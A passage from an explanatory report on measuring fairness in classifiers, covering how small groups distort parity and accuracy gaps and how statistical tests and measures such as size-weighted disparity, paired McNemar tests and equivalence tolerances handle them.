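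In 14 of them, the original parity gap was above 0.2. The tool is designed to narrow the gap, but it did so in only nine of these and widened it in five. Four of those five failures came from two datasets, COMPAS (reoffending among American defendants) and Folktables (census records).

The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The Folktables test set had 20,000 people, including five in one Alaska Native category and 25 in a combined American Indian and Alaska Native category. The study measured the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates with no minimum group size, so these few people could determine the result. It then repeated the calculation using only groups with at least 30 test records.

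| Dataset and model | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Folktables, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
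| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

Without the tiny groups, the tool narrowed the gap in all six cases, and the overall tally rose from 9 of 14 to 13 of 14. (The remaining failure, a random forest that predicted students' results, disappeared when the study chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not already trained on.)

Several of the COMPAS gaps are multiples of one seventh (0.857 is 6/7, 0.714 is 5/7 and 0.571 is 4/7). Gaps like these would arise if the single Native American defendant had the highest or lowest rate and the seven Asian defendants, as a group, had the rate at the other extreme. If so, the decisions about the other 1,227 people had no effect on these gaps.

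Setting a minimum group size of 30 makes the comparison more stable, but at a selection rate of 40%, a group of that size still has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The rule also excludes the smallest groups, so the revised tally does not show whether the new cut-offs were good or bad for the seven Asian defendants. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

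### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues keep the small groups in and change the method instead. Their test compares each group's selection rate with that of everyone else:

1. Count the people selected and the people rejected, both in the group and outside it.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate a confidence interval for the difference in selection rates using the normal approximation.
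3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian estimate. This starts by treating all possible values of the underlying probabilities as equally plausible, updates them with the four counts, and draws many simulated values of the difference. The middle 95% of these form the interval.
4. Report a violation of parity only if the interval excludes zero.

A version of group B with 50 members and 20 people selected would get the Bayesian estimate, because 20 is below 30.

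The Adult data show why small groups need separate treatment. One test set contained two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The normal approximation put their selection rate between 19.2 and 20.4 points below everyone else's, which is far too narrow a range for a group of two. When a group's measured rate is 0% or 100%, r × (1 − r) is zero, so the standard-error formula includes no noise from that group. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two identical decisions always produces the same two decisions. The Bayesian interval ran from 19.0 points below to 48.8 points above. For the 1,522 Black people in the data, the methods agreed to within about a third of a point.

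The choice of 30 as the minimum seems to matter little. In the Adult data, any minimum from 20 to 1,000 led to almost the same number of reported violations. A minimum of 1 added about 60, which were presumably false alarms of the kind just described.

A fixed threshold of 0.1 did worse both at avoiding false alarms and at catching real gaps. It flagged gaps in some small COMPAS groups that could easily have been chance, and missed gaps below 0.1 in some large Adult groups where the evidence was too strong for them to be noise.

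This caution means that the test misses some harm. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a group's results must be for their test to detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of the population, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group needs at least 35 members, and at that size the model must reject all of them. Without discrimination, the model would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the most that a 5% test allows in each direction. Smaller groups fall in what they call the "no-power" zone, where even rejecting every member would not count as a violation.

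A follow-up, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), uses the test's intervals to score only the part of a gap that can't be explained by noise. The score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, so an interval from −18 to −2 points scores 2. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero, however large the measured gap. Small groups tend to have wide intervals, so a group can get this perfect score just because it is small.

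### Why "not significant" does not mean "harmless"

Noise can also hide real gaps. A test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 4.6 points if group B has 1,000 members and nearly 20 points if it has 50. If the college's model truly selected 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a test of its parity gap with those 50 members would miss the difference about two times in three. Comparing flips between two models is more sensitive, but it still can't detect a change of fewer than six people.

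This problem is common in medical data. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, calculated that a test with 2,000 people in each group would detect a true equalized odds gap of 0.05 in 26% of cases, and a test with 8,000 in each group would detect it in 73%. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had as many as 8,000 patients, and the median had 308. A test on a subgroup of that size would almost always find "no significant difference", whether or not the model was harming anyone.

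Testing many groups makes it harder to avoid false alarms without missing real harm. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the model treats them all alike, the auditor will get one false alarm on average. The usual correction requires stronger evidence for each group, which makes real harm to any one of them harder to detect.

To show that a gap is small, an evaluator can decide in advance what size of gap would matter and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. Failing to find a large gap isn't enough. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) does something similar for software that helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. It sets a tolerance of 5 points either way for differences in error rates, and treats a comparison as inconclusive if it had less than an 80% chance of detecting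 a difference that mattered.

With a 5-point tolerance, the college could say that its original model's parity gap is acceptably small when group B has 1,000 members, because the interval of zero plus or minus 3.2 points is within that tolerance. With 50 members, the interval would extend almost 14 points in each direction, so a measured gap of zero would be compatible with both perfect parity and a serious difference in selection rates.

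Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, use this distinction to decide what to do next. Their method uses the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people in the group to choose one of four responses: fix the model, collect more data, monitor it or take no action. The response is to collect more data when the gap could be serious but the group is too small to tell. In their simulations, this method reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the measured gap alone, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed harms. The exact reduction depends on the penalties they assigned to each kind of mistake.

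The college would need data on more former students from group B, because a large group A or precise overall figures can't make up for too few records from group B. If there are only 50 such students, the college may have to wait for another year's results or examine the flipped decisions one by one.

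## How some measures shrink a small group's harm

Some measures multiply what happens to a group by the group's share of the population, so a serious harm to 1% of the college's applicants would barely change them. Collecting more data would reduce noise, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

The parity gap doesn't shrink in this way when a group is small, because the college calculates each selection rate within its own group. If it selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the gap is 20 points whether B makes up half of the applicants or 1%. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) defines both the parity gap and the accuracy difference this way, dividing each group's counts by that group's size.

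In the same paper, Brzezinski and colleagues class both measures as "not immune" to changes in group size. They generated all 553,270,671 possible sets of results for 56 people and counted how often each value of each measure occurred. "Not immune" means that the pattern of possible gaps changes with group size, although a given pair of selection rates still produces the same gap. For example, if one group has only two of the 56 people, its selection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which changes the gaps that can occur.

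### The same gap at three group sizes

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size. Group B has 10% of the students, so its 24-point loss lowered overall accuracy by only 2.4 points. If B had 1% of the students, the fall would have been 0.24 points.

An evaluator can choose different weights. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, discuss a population in which 90% of people belong to one group. A planner could give that group's errors a weight of 0.9, or give each group's errors a weight of 0.5 so that the larger group doesn't count for more. With equal weights, the college's average accuracy would have fallen by 12 points.

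Covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, shrinks in a similar way. Score each prediction 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each person 1 for membership of group B and 0 for group A. If p is B's share of the population, then:

- covariance = p × (selection rate of B − overall selection rate)
- overall selection rate = p × selection rate of B + (1 − p) × selection rate of A

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

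- covariance = p × (1 − p) × (selection rate of B − selection rate of A)

The table applies this to selection rates of 40% for A and 20% for B, ignoring minus signs. It also includes two related measures, correlation and mutual information. Correlation is covariance divided by the spread of both quantities, and mutual information is how much you can learn about a person's prediction from their group. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) lists both among the measures researchers have used to train models towards parity.

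| Measure | B is 50% of people | B is 10% | B is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Covariance | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Correlation | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Overall selection rate | 30% | 38% | 39.8% |
| A's distance from the overall rate | 10 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| B's distance from the overall rate | 10 points | 18 points | 19.8 points |

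A fixed limit on covariance is therefore much looser for small groups. A limit of 0.01 allows a parity gap of 4 percentage points if B is half the population and 11 points if B is a tenth. If B is 1% of the population, the limit allows any gap, even if the model accepts everyone in A and nobody in B.

The last two rows compare each group with the overall selection rate instead of with the other group. The majority largely determines the overall rate, so its own rate is always close to it, and almost the whole gap between the groups appears as the minority's distance from the overall rate. This comparison can hide harm to a majority. Suppose a favoured 10% of applicants had a selection rate of 60% and everyone else had 40%. The overall rate would be 42%, so the other 90% would be only 2 points below it, despite being 20 points below the favoured group.

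Adding the two distances gives the parity gap, whatever the group sizes. Lei and colleagues measure parity violation with such a sum, but they count yes and no answers separately, so with two groups their measure equals twice the gap.

### Why one well-known measure weights groups by size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, deliberately multiply by group size. For each group, they calculate:

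- weighted disparity = group's share of the population × | group's selection rate − overall selection rate |

A model passes if no group's result exceeds a chosen tolerance. With two groups, both results equal the covariance in the table. A group whose share is smaller than the tolerance can't make a model fail, even if the model rejects every member of that group.

Kearns and colleagues wanted to check a very large number of overlapping groups. They imagined a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so checking race and sex separately doesn't reveal that the classifier rejects every Black woman. But an auditor can't insist on parity for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

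Kearns and colleagues weight each group's disparity by the group's share for a statistical reason. The standard error of a selection rate grows as a group gets smaller, but multiplying it by the group's share more than offsets this growth. They prove that an auditor with enough data can estimate the weighted disparity accurately for all the groups at once. The amount of data needed depends on how complex the collection of groups is, not on the size of the smallest group.

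But the weighting shrinks the disparity along with the noise, so the college would know no more about group B than before. With 50 people in group B and 9,000 in A, weighting reduces the 14-point margin of error on B's selection rate to less than 0.1 points, but it also reduces a 20-point gap to about 0.1 points.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weighting gives the least protection to minorities, who often face the most discrimination. In their example, 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority get a favourable outcome. The weighted disparity is 0.175 if the groups are equal in size and 0.007 if the minority is 1% of the population. Foulds and colleagues propose a measure based on the largest ratio between any two groups' rates, so its value doesn't depend on group size.

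In the Adult census data, the disparity between racial groups was almost as large as the disparity between the sexes under Foulds and colleagues' ratio measure (0.92 against 1.03), but less than a third as large under the weighted measure (0.013 against 0.043).

Dividing people more finely can lower the weighted measure, because each group's share gets smaller. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the measure was 0.066 for groups defined by sex and 0.060 for groups defined by both sex and race. The ordinary parity gap can't fall when groups are divided. A broad group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so at least one subgroup is at least as far from the other groups as the broad group was.

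Foulds and colleagues accept that without the weight, an auditor needs a reasonable amount of data on every group. They think this is often feasible with two or three attributes, which typically define between 4 and 32 groups. Their measure suits a short list of groups that someone has reason to worry about, while Kearns and colleagues' suits a search through thousands. The college is worried about one known group, so it has little reason to weight by size.

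### How group size changes the model itself

Group size can also affect the predictions themselves, because standard training minimises the average error over all training records. That average weights each group by its size, as overall accuracy does.

Suppose that 10% of each group has a particular mix of grades and subjects, and that 60% of the group B applicants with this profile would pass the course, compared with 45% of those in group A. A model that ignores group membership has to make the same prediction for all of them. If the groups are equal in size, 52.5% of the applicants with this profile would pass, so predicting a pass is most accurate. If B is only 10% of the population, the figure is 46.5%, so predicting a fail is most accurate.

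Changing that answer from yes to no lowers both groups' selection rates by 10 points, so the parity gap doesn't change. Accuracy rises by 1 point in group A and falls by 2 points in group B. If 40% of each group would pass overall, the true positive rate falls by about 11 points in A and 15 in B. No amount of extra data would change this as long as B's share stayed at 10%, because the model already makes the best single decision for the whole population.

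Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a general result of this kind. It concerns the most accurate possible model that applies one rule to both groups:

- gap in true positive rates ≥ constant × (majority's share − 1/2)

The bound grows in proportion to the imbalance as long as the constant stays about the same. For the constant to be positive, several conditions must hold:

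- among people whom the model only just rejects, minority members are more likely to have a positive label than majority members with the same features;
- the minority makes up a larger share of the people with positive labels in this region than it does of people with positive labels overall;
- enough people with positive labels fall in this region;
- if the groups were equal in size, the minority's true positive rate would be no higher than the majority's.

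These conditions are fairly hard to meet, particularly the first. If the minority has a lower base rate, its members tend to be less likely to have a positive label than similar majority members, which makes the result less likely to hold. The theorem also doesn't directly cover selection rates, which fell equally in the college example above.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect with simulated data. They cut the minority from 3,000 people to 60 while keeping the training set at 6,000 people and the base rates equal. The gap in true positive rates generally widened, while overall performance stayed fairly stable. Adding synthetic minority records until the groups were the same size narrowed the gap substantially, though the results became unstable when the minority was very small.

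### Parity-constrained training favours the majority's base rate

Lei and colleagues studied models deliberately trained towards parity. When base rates differ, a model that must reach parity makes the fewest mistakes overall when they fall on the smaller group, as in Google's admissions example. If group A has 90% of the people, moving the shared selection rate one point closer to A's base rate removes up to 0.9 points of overall error through group A and adds only 0.1 points through group B. Overall error is therefore lowest when the shared rate equals A's base rate.

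The same argument works for a majority of 51%, because 0.51 is still more than 0.49. Lei and colleagues prove that when one group has more than half the population, the most accurate model with exact parity gives every group a selection rate equal to the majority's base rate. The proof assumes that a person's features and group fully determine their label, and that training can choose any rule, including one that uses group membership or chance. (A further theorem replaces the first assumption with a different one.)

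For models that only come close to parity, the theorem limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the majority's base rate. The limit depends on the majority's size. With a parity gap of up to 2 points, it is 4.5 points for a majority of 90%. For a majority of 51%, it is over 100 points, so it rules out no selection rate.

Lei and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments. They sampled the COMPAS data so that white defendants were a 20% minority, then trained a neural network to predict reoffending with and without a parity penalty.

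| | No parity penalty | Parity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend, majority | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Predicted to reoffend, minority | 25.3% | 51.0% |
| Demographic parity gap | 28.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Overall accuracy | 68.0% | 66.8% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap, but almost all of the change was in predictions for the minority, whose members became twice as likely to be predicted to reoffend. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Lei and colleagues then trained the model to perform well even if the groups' shares differed from those in the data. This moved both groups' rates of predicted reoffending to about 38%, roughly halfway between the original two, and accuracy was 66.0%.

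Another experiment measured the harm to a minority in simulated federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. It divided the Adult data among four clients, with women making up 80% of the first client's records and 20% of each of the others'. With a parity penalty, the first client's own parity gap fell from 20.8 points to 2.2, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 74.8%. Accuracy for the other three fell from 90.3% to 89.9%.

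The average loss across the four clients was 2.2 points, which again looks small. The first client would have done better with its own parity-constrained model, which had 79.0% accuracy and a gap of 3.2 points.

### When group size alone makes no difference on average

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They used more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They randomly assigned applicants to two invented groups, in splits of 50/50, 90/10 and 99/1. For each split, they repeated the assignment ten times and trained six types of model.

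On average, the models' false positive and false negative rates were the same in both groups, even with the 99/1 split. The results varied much more from one repetition to the next when the groups were very unequal in size, and some of the models were clearly unfair to one group or the other. Much of this variation is probably the kind of noise described in the previous section. If applications arrived at a steady rate, a 1% minority would have had only about a dozen fraudulent applications in the two months of test data.

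The findings are compatible because a coin toss makes the two groups alike in everything except size. People with the same features are equally likely to have a positive label in either group, so Ma and colleagues' first condition fails. The base rates are also equal, so training towards parity should not pull the minority away from its base rate.

Real groups often differ, but the effect isn't always large. Brzezinski and colleagues trained six types of model on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult data, with equal base rates for men and women, and varied the share of women from 1% to 99%. The average results for all six fairness measures, including the parity gap and the accuracy difference, changed little. But the test sets had only about 360 people, with about four women at the lowest share, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

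The college could check whether group B's size is part of the problem by retraining the model, giving each group equal total weight. If the training data have the same nine-to-one split as the test data, each group B record would count nine times as much as a group A record. A rise in group B's accuracy would suggest that the original training had favoured group A because of its size. This would require a reasonable number of group B records, because the extra weight also magnifies any quirks in them. Fallah and colleagues show that when data are limited, estimation error can raise one group's error rate while lowering the other's, even if the weighted average hardly changes.

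## Measuring accuracy by group, and in what sense it is more robust

Measuring group B's accuracy before and after a change is the most direct way to find out whether the change has made predictions for the group worse. The answer depends on what the college holds fixed between the two measurements and on how it summarises the results.

### Running the comparison

1. Choose a test set of former students whom neither model has trained on, and use the same people for both models.
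2. Settle the labels before looking at either model's predictions.
3. Run both models on everyone, and record whether each model was right about each person.
4. Calculate each group's accuracy under each model.
5. Choose a summary that answers the question at hand.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) shows how using the wrong labels can hide a loss of accuracy. The experiment trained a chain of classifiers, each on labels supplied by the one before it. On two sets of coloured digit images, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. But when each classifier was scored against its predecessor's labels, it appeared nearly 100% accurate, with almost no equalized odds gap. If the college treated the original model's predictions as the right answers, it would likewise be measuring only how far the two models agree.

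Some changes also involve chance. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, study a training method that protects privacy by adding random noise, so each run produces a slightly different model. They define a group's accuracy drop as its original accuracy minus its average accuracy across such runs. If the college's change involves retraining, the college should ideally repeat the training several times, so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky run.

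### Choosing a summary

There are several ways to summarise the accuracy figures, and each answers a different question.

| Summary | Question it answers | College example |
|---|---|---|
| One group's accuracy drop | Did the change make predictions worse for this group? | 24 points for B, 0 for A |
| Difference between the groups' drops | Did one group lose more than the other? | B lost 24 points more |
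| Accuracy difference in the changed model | Which group does the model now get right more often? | A, by 24 points |
| Largest gap among several groups | How unequal is the model's accuracy at most? | 24 points |
| Worst group's accuracy | How accurate is the model for the group it predicts least well? | 64% |

The first four are all 24 points here only because the two groups started with equal accuracy and group A's accuracy did not fall. The table below shows two invented cases in which the groups start with unequal accuracy.

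| | B starts ahead | B starts behind |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | 84% → 84% | 92% → 86% |
| Accuracy, B | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% |
| Accuracy difference, A − B | −6 → −1 points | 12 → 6 points |
| Accuracy drop, A | 0 | 6 points |
| Accuracy drop, B | 5 points | 0 |
| Worst group's accuracy | 84% → 84% | 80% → 80% |

When B starts ahead, the change lowers accuracy only for B, but the gap between the groups narrows and the worst group's accuracy stays the same. Someone who looked only at the gap would call this an improvement. When B starts behind, only A loses accuracy, but the changed model is still 6 points less accurate for B, so someone who looked only at that difference might conclude that the change hurt B.

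Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, turn this distinction into two separate criteria for models that someone has shrunk by removing some of their parameters. One limits the accuracy difference in the smaller model, and the other limits the difference between the groups' accuracy drops. A simple identity connects the two, provided the differences keep their signs:

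- drop of B − drop of A = new accuracy difference − old accuracy difference

When B starts ahead, the signed difference changes by −1 − (−6) = 5 points. An evaluator who reported absolute differences would get 1 − 6 = −5 and conclude that the change had favored B.

The difference between two groups' accuracy drops leaves out any loss the groups share, so Esipova and colleagues want each group's drop to be small, as well as the gap between the drops. For the college, group B's own accuracy drop is the place to start, because it directly measures whether the model has got worse for B. The difference between the drops then shows whether the loss fell mainly on B.

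The largest gap and the worst group's accuracy are handy when there are too many groups to compare one by one, but they don't say which group they describe. If the minimum rises, the group that was worst off before must have gained, but any of the others may have lost accuracy. (A minimum does have one advantage over a gap, which is that it can't improve merely because some other group gets worse.)

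Noise also distorts both summaries, as Lum and colleagues found for gaps in general. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 88% for each of ten groups, and the test set contains 50 people from each. On average, the largest measured gap would be about 14 points and the lowest measured accuracy about 81%.

### Testing whether the drop is real

The college could use McNemar's test on a change in accuracy as well as on a change in selection rate. With yes-or-no predictions, every changed decision turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Both tests therefore count the same changed decisions, but the test for selection rate groups them by whether they changed to yes or to no, and the test for accuracy groups them by whether they became right or wrong.

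If the changed model flipped only the minimum of 240 decisions in group B, the flips had no tendency towards yes or no, but all 240 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose this test for language models that someone has modified to run more cheaply. It needs two counts, the people whose answers are newly wrong and those whose answers are newly right:

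- accuracy drop = (newly wrong − newly right) / n

As before, the p-value is the probability that the same number of coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. With few flips, the college should calculate this exactly. With more, it can use an approximation. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion*, a study of plant-community classifiers, switches to this approximation at 25 flips:

- test statistic = ( | newly wrong − newly right | − 1 )² / (newly wrong + newly right)

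A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Group B's accuracy before and after the change doesn't determine how many answers became wrong and how many became right. In a group of 1,000, a fall from 88% to 64% means that 240 more answers became wrong than became right. The changed model could have made 240 new mistakes and corrected none, or made 360 new mistakes and corrected all 120 of the original model's. The table shows both extremes, the equivalent results for a group of 50, and a milder change that lowers the group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

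| Members of B | Newly wrong | Newly right | Accuracy drop | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 0 | 24 points | far below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 360 | 120 | 24 points | far below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 4 points | about 0.001% |
| 50 | 12 | 0 | 24 points | 0.05% |
| 50 | 18 | 6 | 24 points | 2.3% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 4 points | 62.5% |

A 24-point drop is statistically significant in a group of 50, however the flips are distributed. A 4-point drop is clearly detectable in a group of 1,000 but indistinguishable from chance in a group of 50. In a group of 1,000, the 95% interval around the 24-point drop is ±2.6 points with 240 flips and ±4.0 points with 480.

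Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which tests only whether the model got worse. This halves the p-values in the table, so five newly wrong answers, instead of six, are enough for significance when there are no newly right ones. In a group of 50, that is still a 10-point drop in accuracy. The college must also choose the one-sided test before it sees the results.

Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two accuracies as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large when accuracy is around 50% and about 10% of answers flip, which they consider typical of compressed language models. In one of their tests, a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B lost only 0.79% in accuracy across several datasets, but the paired test gave a p-value of about 1 in 59,000.

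They also warn against treating the number of flips as evidence of harm. Even an unmodified language model can give different answers when it runs on different hardware or processes requests in different batches, so harm should be judged by whether more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Is the accuracy difference more robust than the parity gap?

The accuracy difference is arguably more robust than the parity gap, but the argument is much stronger for some meanings of "robust" than for others.

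The claim that accuracy by group is more robust than demographic parity is strongest if "robust" means that opposite kinds of error can't hide each other within a group. False positives and false negatives cancel in a selection rate, but both lower accuracy. Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the documentation for a tool that checks models for bias, notes that loan decisions can be much less accurate for one age group than for another even if both receive loans at nearly the same rate. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, though, so two groups can have equal accuracy but very different mixes of them.

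Accuracy counts the cancelled errors because it uses true labels, but this also makes it vulnerable when the labels are wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested how sensitive several fairness measures are to biased measurement, using three types of model on 14 datasets. Demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on outcomes, such as equalized odds. The parity gap is therefore the more robust measure for some purposes.

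Wyllie and colleagues tried to repair their chain of classifiers by balancing the groups and labels in each training batch. On one set of digit images, the parity gap kept falling after generation 15, while the accuracy difference and the equalized odds gap rose. They point out that both rising measures treat the original labels as correct, although those labels may be biased. If an intervention deliberately departs from biased labels, a larger accuracy difference may not mean it has failed.

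"Robust" can also mean that a measure doesn't penalise a model for making correct predictions. As Zhao and colleagues note, accuracy parity doesn't rule out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. In Google's admissions example, a perfect model would have a demographic parity gap of 31 points but an accuracy difference of zero.

Real models make mistakes, so the more useful comparison is between models that are equally good at recognising qualified and unqualified applicants in each group. For such a model:

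- accuracy difference = difference in base rates × | true positive rate − true negative rate |

The true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. With the college's original true positive rate of 0.85 and true negative rate of 0.90, the accuracy difference in the admissions example would be only 1.6 points, compared with a parity gap of 23 points. But if the model recognised 50% of qualified applicants and 95% of unqualified ones, the accuracy difference would be 14 points, even though those rates were the same in both groups. The accuracy difference is therefore much less sensitive to base rates when the two rates are similar, but base rates can still affect it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) goes further, arguing that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative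 data reflect real-world disparities.

### How much accuracy helps with small groups

The case for accuracy as the more robust measure is weakest if "robust" means less affected by small samples. Accuracy and selection rate are both shares of the whole group, so they have the same standard-error formula. A good model's accuracy still usually varies less from sample to sample than its selection rate, because shares near 0% or 100% vary less than shares near 50%, and accuracy is usually closer to 100% than selection rate is to either end.

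With 50 people in group B, the standard error is 4.6 points for an accuracy of 88% and 6.9 points for a selection rate of 40%. Measuring the selection rate as precisely as the accuracy would take about 114 people. Accuracy's advantage is modest, and it shrinks as the model gets worse. At the changed model's 64% accuracy, the standard error is 6.8 points, almost the same as for the selection rate. At 50% accuracy, it is 7.1 points, slightly larger. If a model selects very few people, the selection rate can be more precise than the accuracy, even when accuracy is high.

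Brzezinski and colleagues found no difference in stability between the two measures. The accuracy difference and the parity gap had identical distributions across all possible sets of results for 56 people, because replacing true negatives with false positives in the formula for accuracy gives the formula for selection rate. The calculation gives very inaccurate models the same weight as accurate ones, so it leaves out the advantage of high accuracy. In their tests on the Adult data, both measures were more stable than the gap in true positive rates as the share of people with positive labels varied.

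Experiments on predicting people's occupations led to a recommendation in favour of the parity gap for small samples. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis, used about 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. She drew 50 samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a small language model on 70% of each sample to predict the person's occupation. She then used the other 30% to compare men and women on three measures:

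- the selection rate, such as the share of women whom the model labels as surgeons;
- the true positive rate, such as the share of women surgeons whom it labels as surgeons;
- precision, such as the share of women labelled as surgeons who really are surgeons.

In the smaller samples, the gaps were so unstable that some models appeared to favour men and others women in the same occupation. The selection-rate gap varied least. For surgeons, its variance was about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 and 0.2 for the other two gaps. Jourdan attributes this to the number of people each measure counts. In the smallest test sets, the models labelled 41 people as surgeons, 30 of them correctly. The selection rate counts all 41, but the other two measures count only those 30. She therefore recommends the selection-rate gap for small datasets.

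The number of people in each rate's denominator probably matters more. Each sample of 10,000 included 51 women surgeons, so a test set would have had only about 15, and the women's true positive rate is calculated from those 15. The selection rate is calculated from all the women in the test set. It was also very low, since 41 people are only 1.4% of a test set of 3,000, and a rate that close to zero can't vary much in absolute terms. Part of the measure's stability therefore comes from its small values, and doesn't show that it is better at detecting unfairness.

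Jourdan's objection to true positive rates applies less to accuracy, because accuracy uses every member of the group. With 50 people in group B and a base rate of 40%, the true positive rate is calculated from only 20 people and has a standard error of 8.0 points, compared with 4.6 for accuracy. In still smaller groups, such rates can produce absurd results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible, in one COMPAS evaluation. The gap fell to 0.296 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded.

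A stable measure can still miss the harm that matters. If a model failed to recognise any of the 15 women surgeons but made no other mistakes about women, its accuracy for women on the question "surgeon or not?" would still be about 99%. Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), who first reported the experiments in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, similarly argue that stability should be considered alongside what a measure means in a given application, not instead of it. They advise using several measures together.

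For very small groups, the college could also estimate accuracy differently. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression to the results instead of analysing each group separately. This was considerably more accurate than the usual method, especially for small groups, and gave reliable estimates even for some with fewer than 25 people. The college would have to check that the regression's assumptions suited group B, because the estimate for such a small group would depend heavily on those assumptions.

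## When accuracy differences mislead

Even precise estimates of each group's accuracy can mislead about who is being harmed. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally and is calculated as if every label were correct. Some groups are also easier to predict than others, no matter how good the model is.

### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

Suppose the college tests a third model on two groups of 1,000 students, and 40% of each group would pass the course. In the first group, the model admits all 400 who would pass, plus 120 who would fail. In the second group, it admits nobody who would fail, but it turns away 120 who would pass.

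| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 120 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 120 |
| Group accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Selection rate | 52% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0 |

The accuracy difference is zero, but the parity gap is 24 points. This model rejects 30% of the students in the second group who would pass, and none of those in the first. The changed model had the reverse problem, because its mistakes cancelled out in the selection rate but not in accuracy.

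In medicine, equal accuracy can hide dangerous errors. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases with 85% accuracy in every group. In one group, its only mistake is to classify routine patients as urgent, which wastes some appointments. In another, its only mistake is to classify emergency patients as routine, and some of them may die.

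The parity gap and the accuracy difference work well together here. A group's selection rate depends on its net error and its accuracy on its total error, so anyone who also knows the base rate can work out both kinds of mistake:

- false positive share = (error rate + selection rate − base rate) / 2
- false negative share = (error rate − selection rate + base rate) / 2

If two groups have the same base rate, and both the parity gap and the accuracy difference are zero, the groups must have the same share of false positives and the same share of false negatives. Neither measure guarantees this by itself.

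The guarantee fails when base rates differ. In Google's admissions example, 44% of majority applicants and 75% of minority applicants were qualified. Suppose the university admitted about 59% of each group, taking every qualified majority applicant and no unqualified minority applicant. Both groups would have an error rate of about 16%, so the demographic parity difference and the accuracy difference would both be zero. But the errors would favor the majority, because they would all be unqualified majority applicants admitted or qualified minority applicants rejected.

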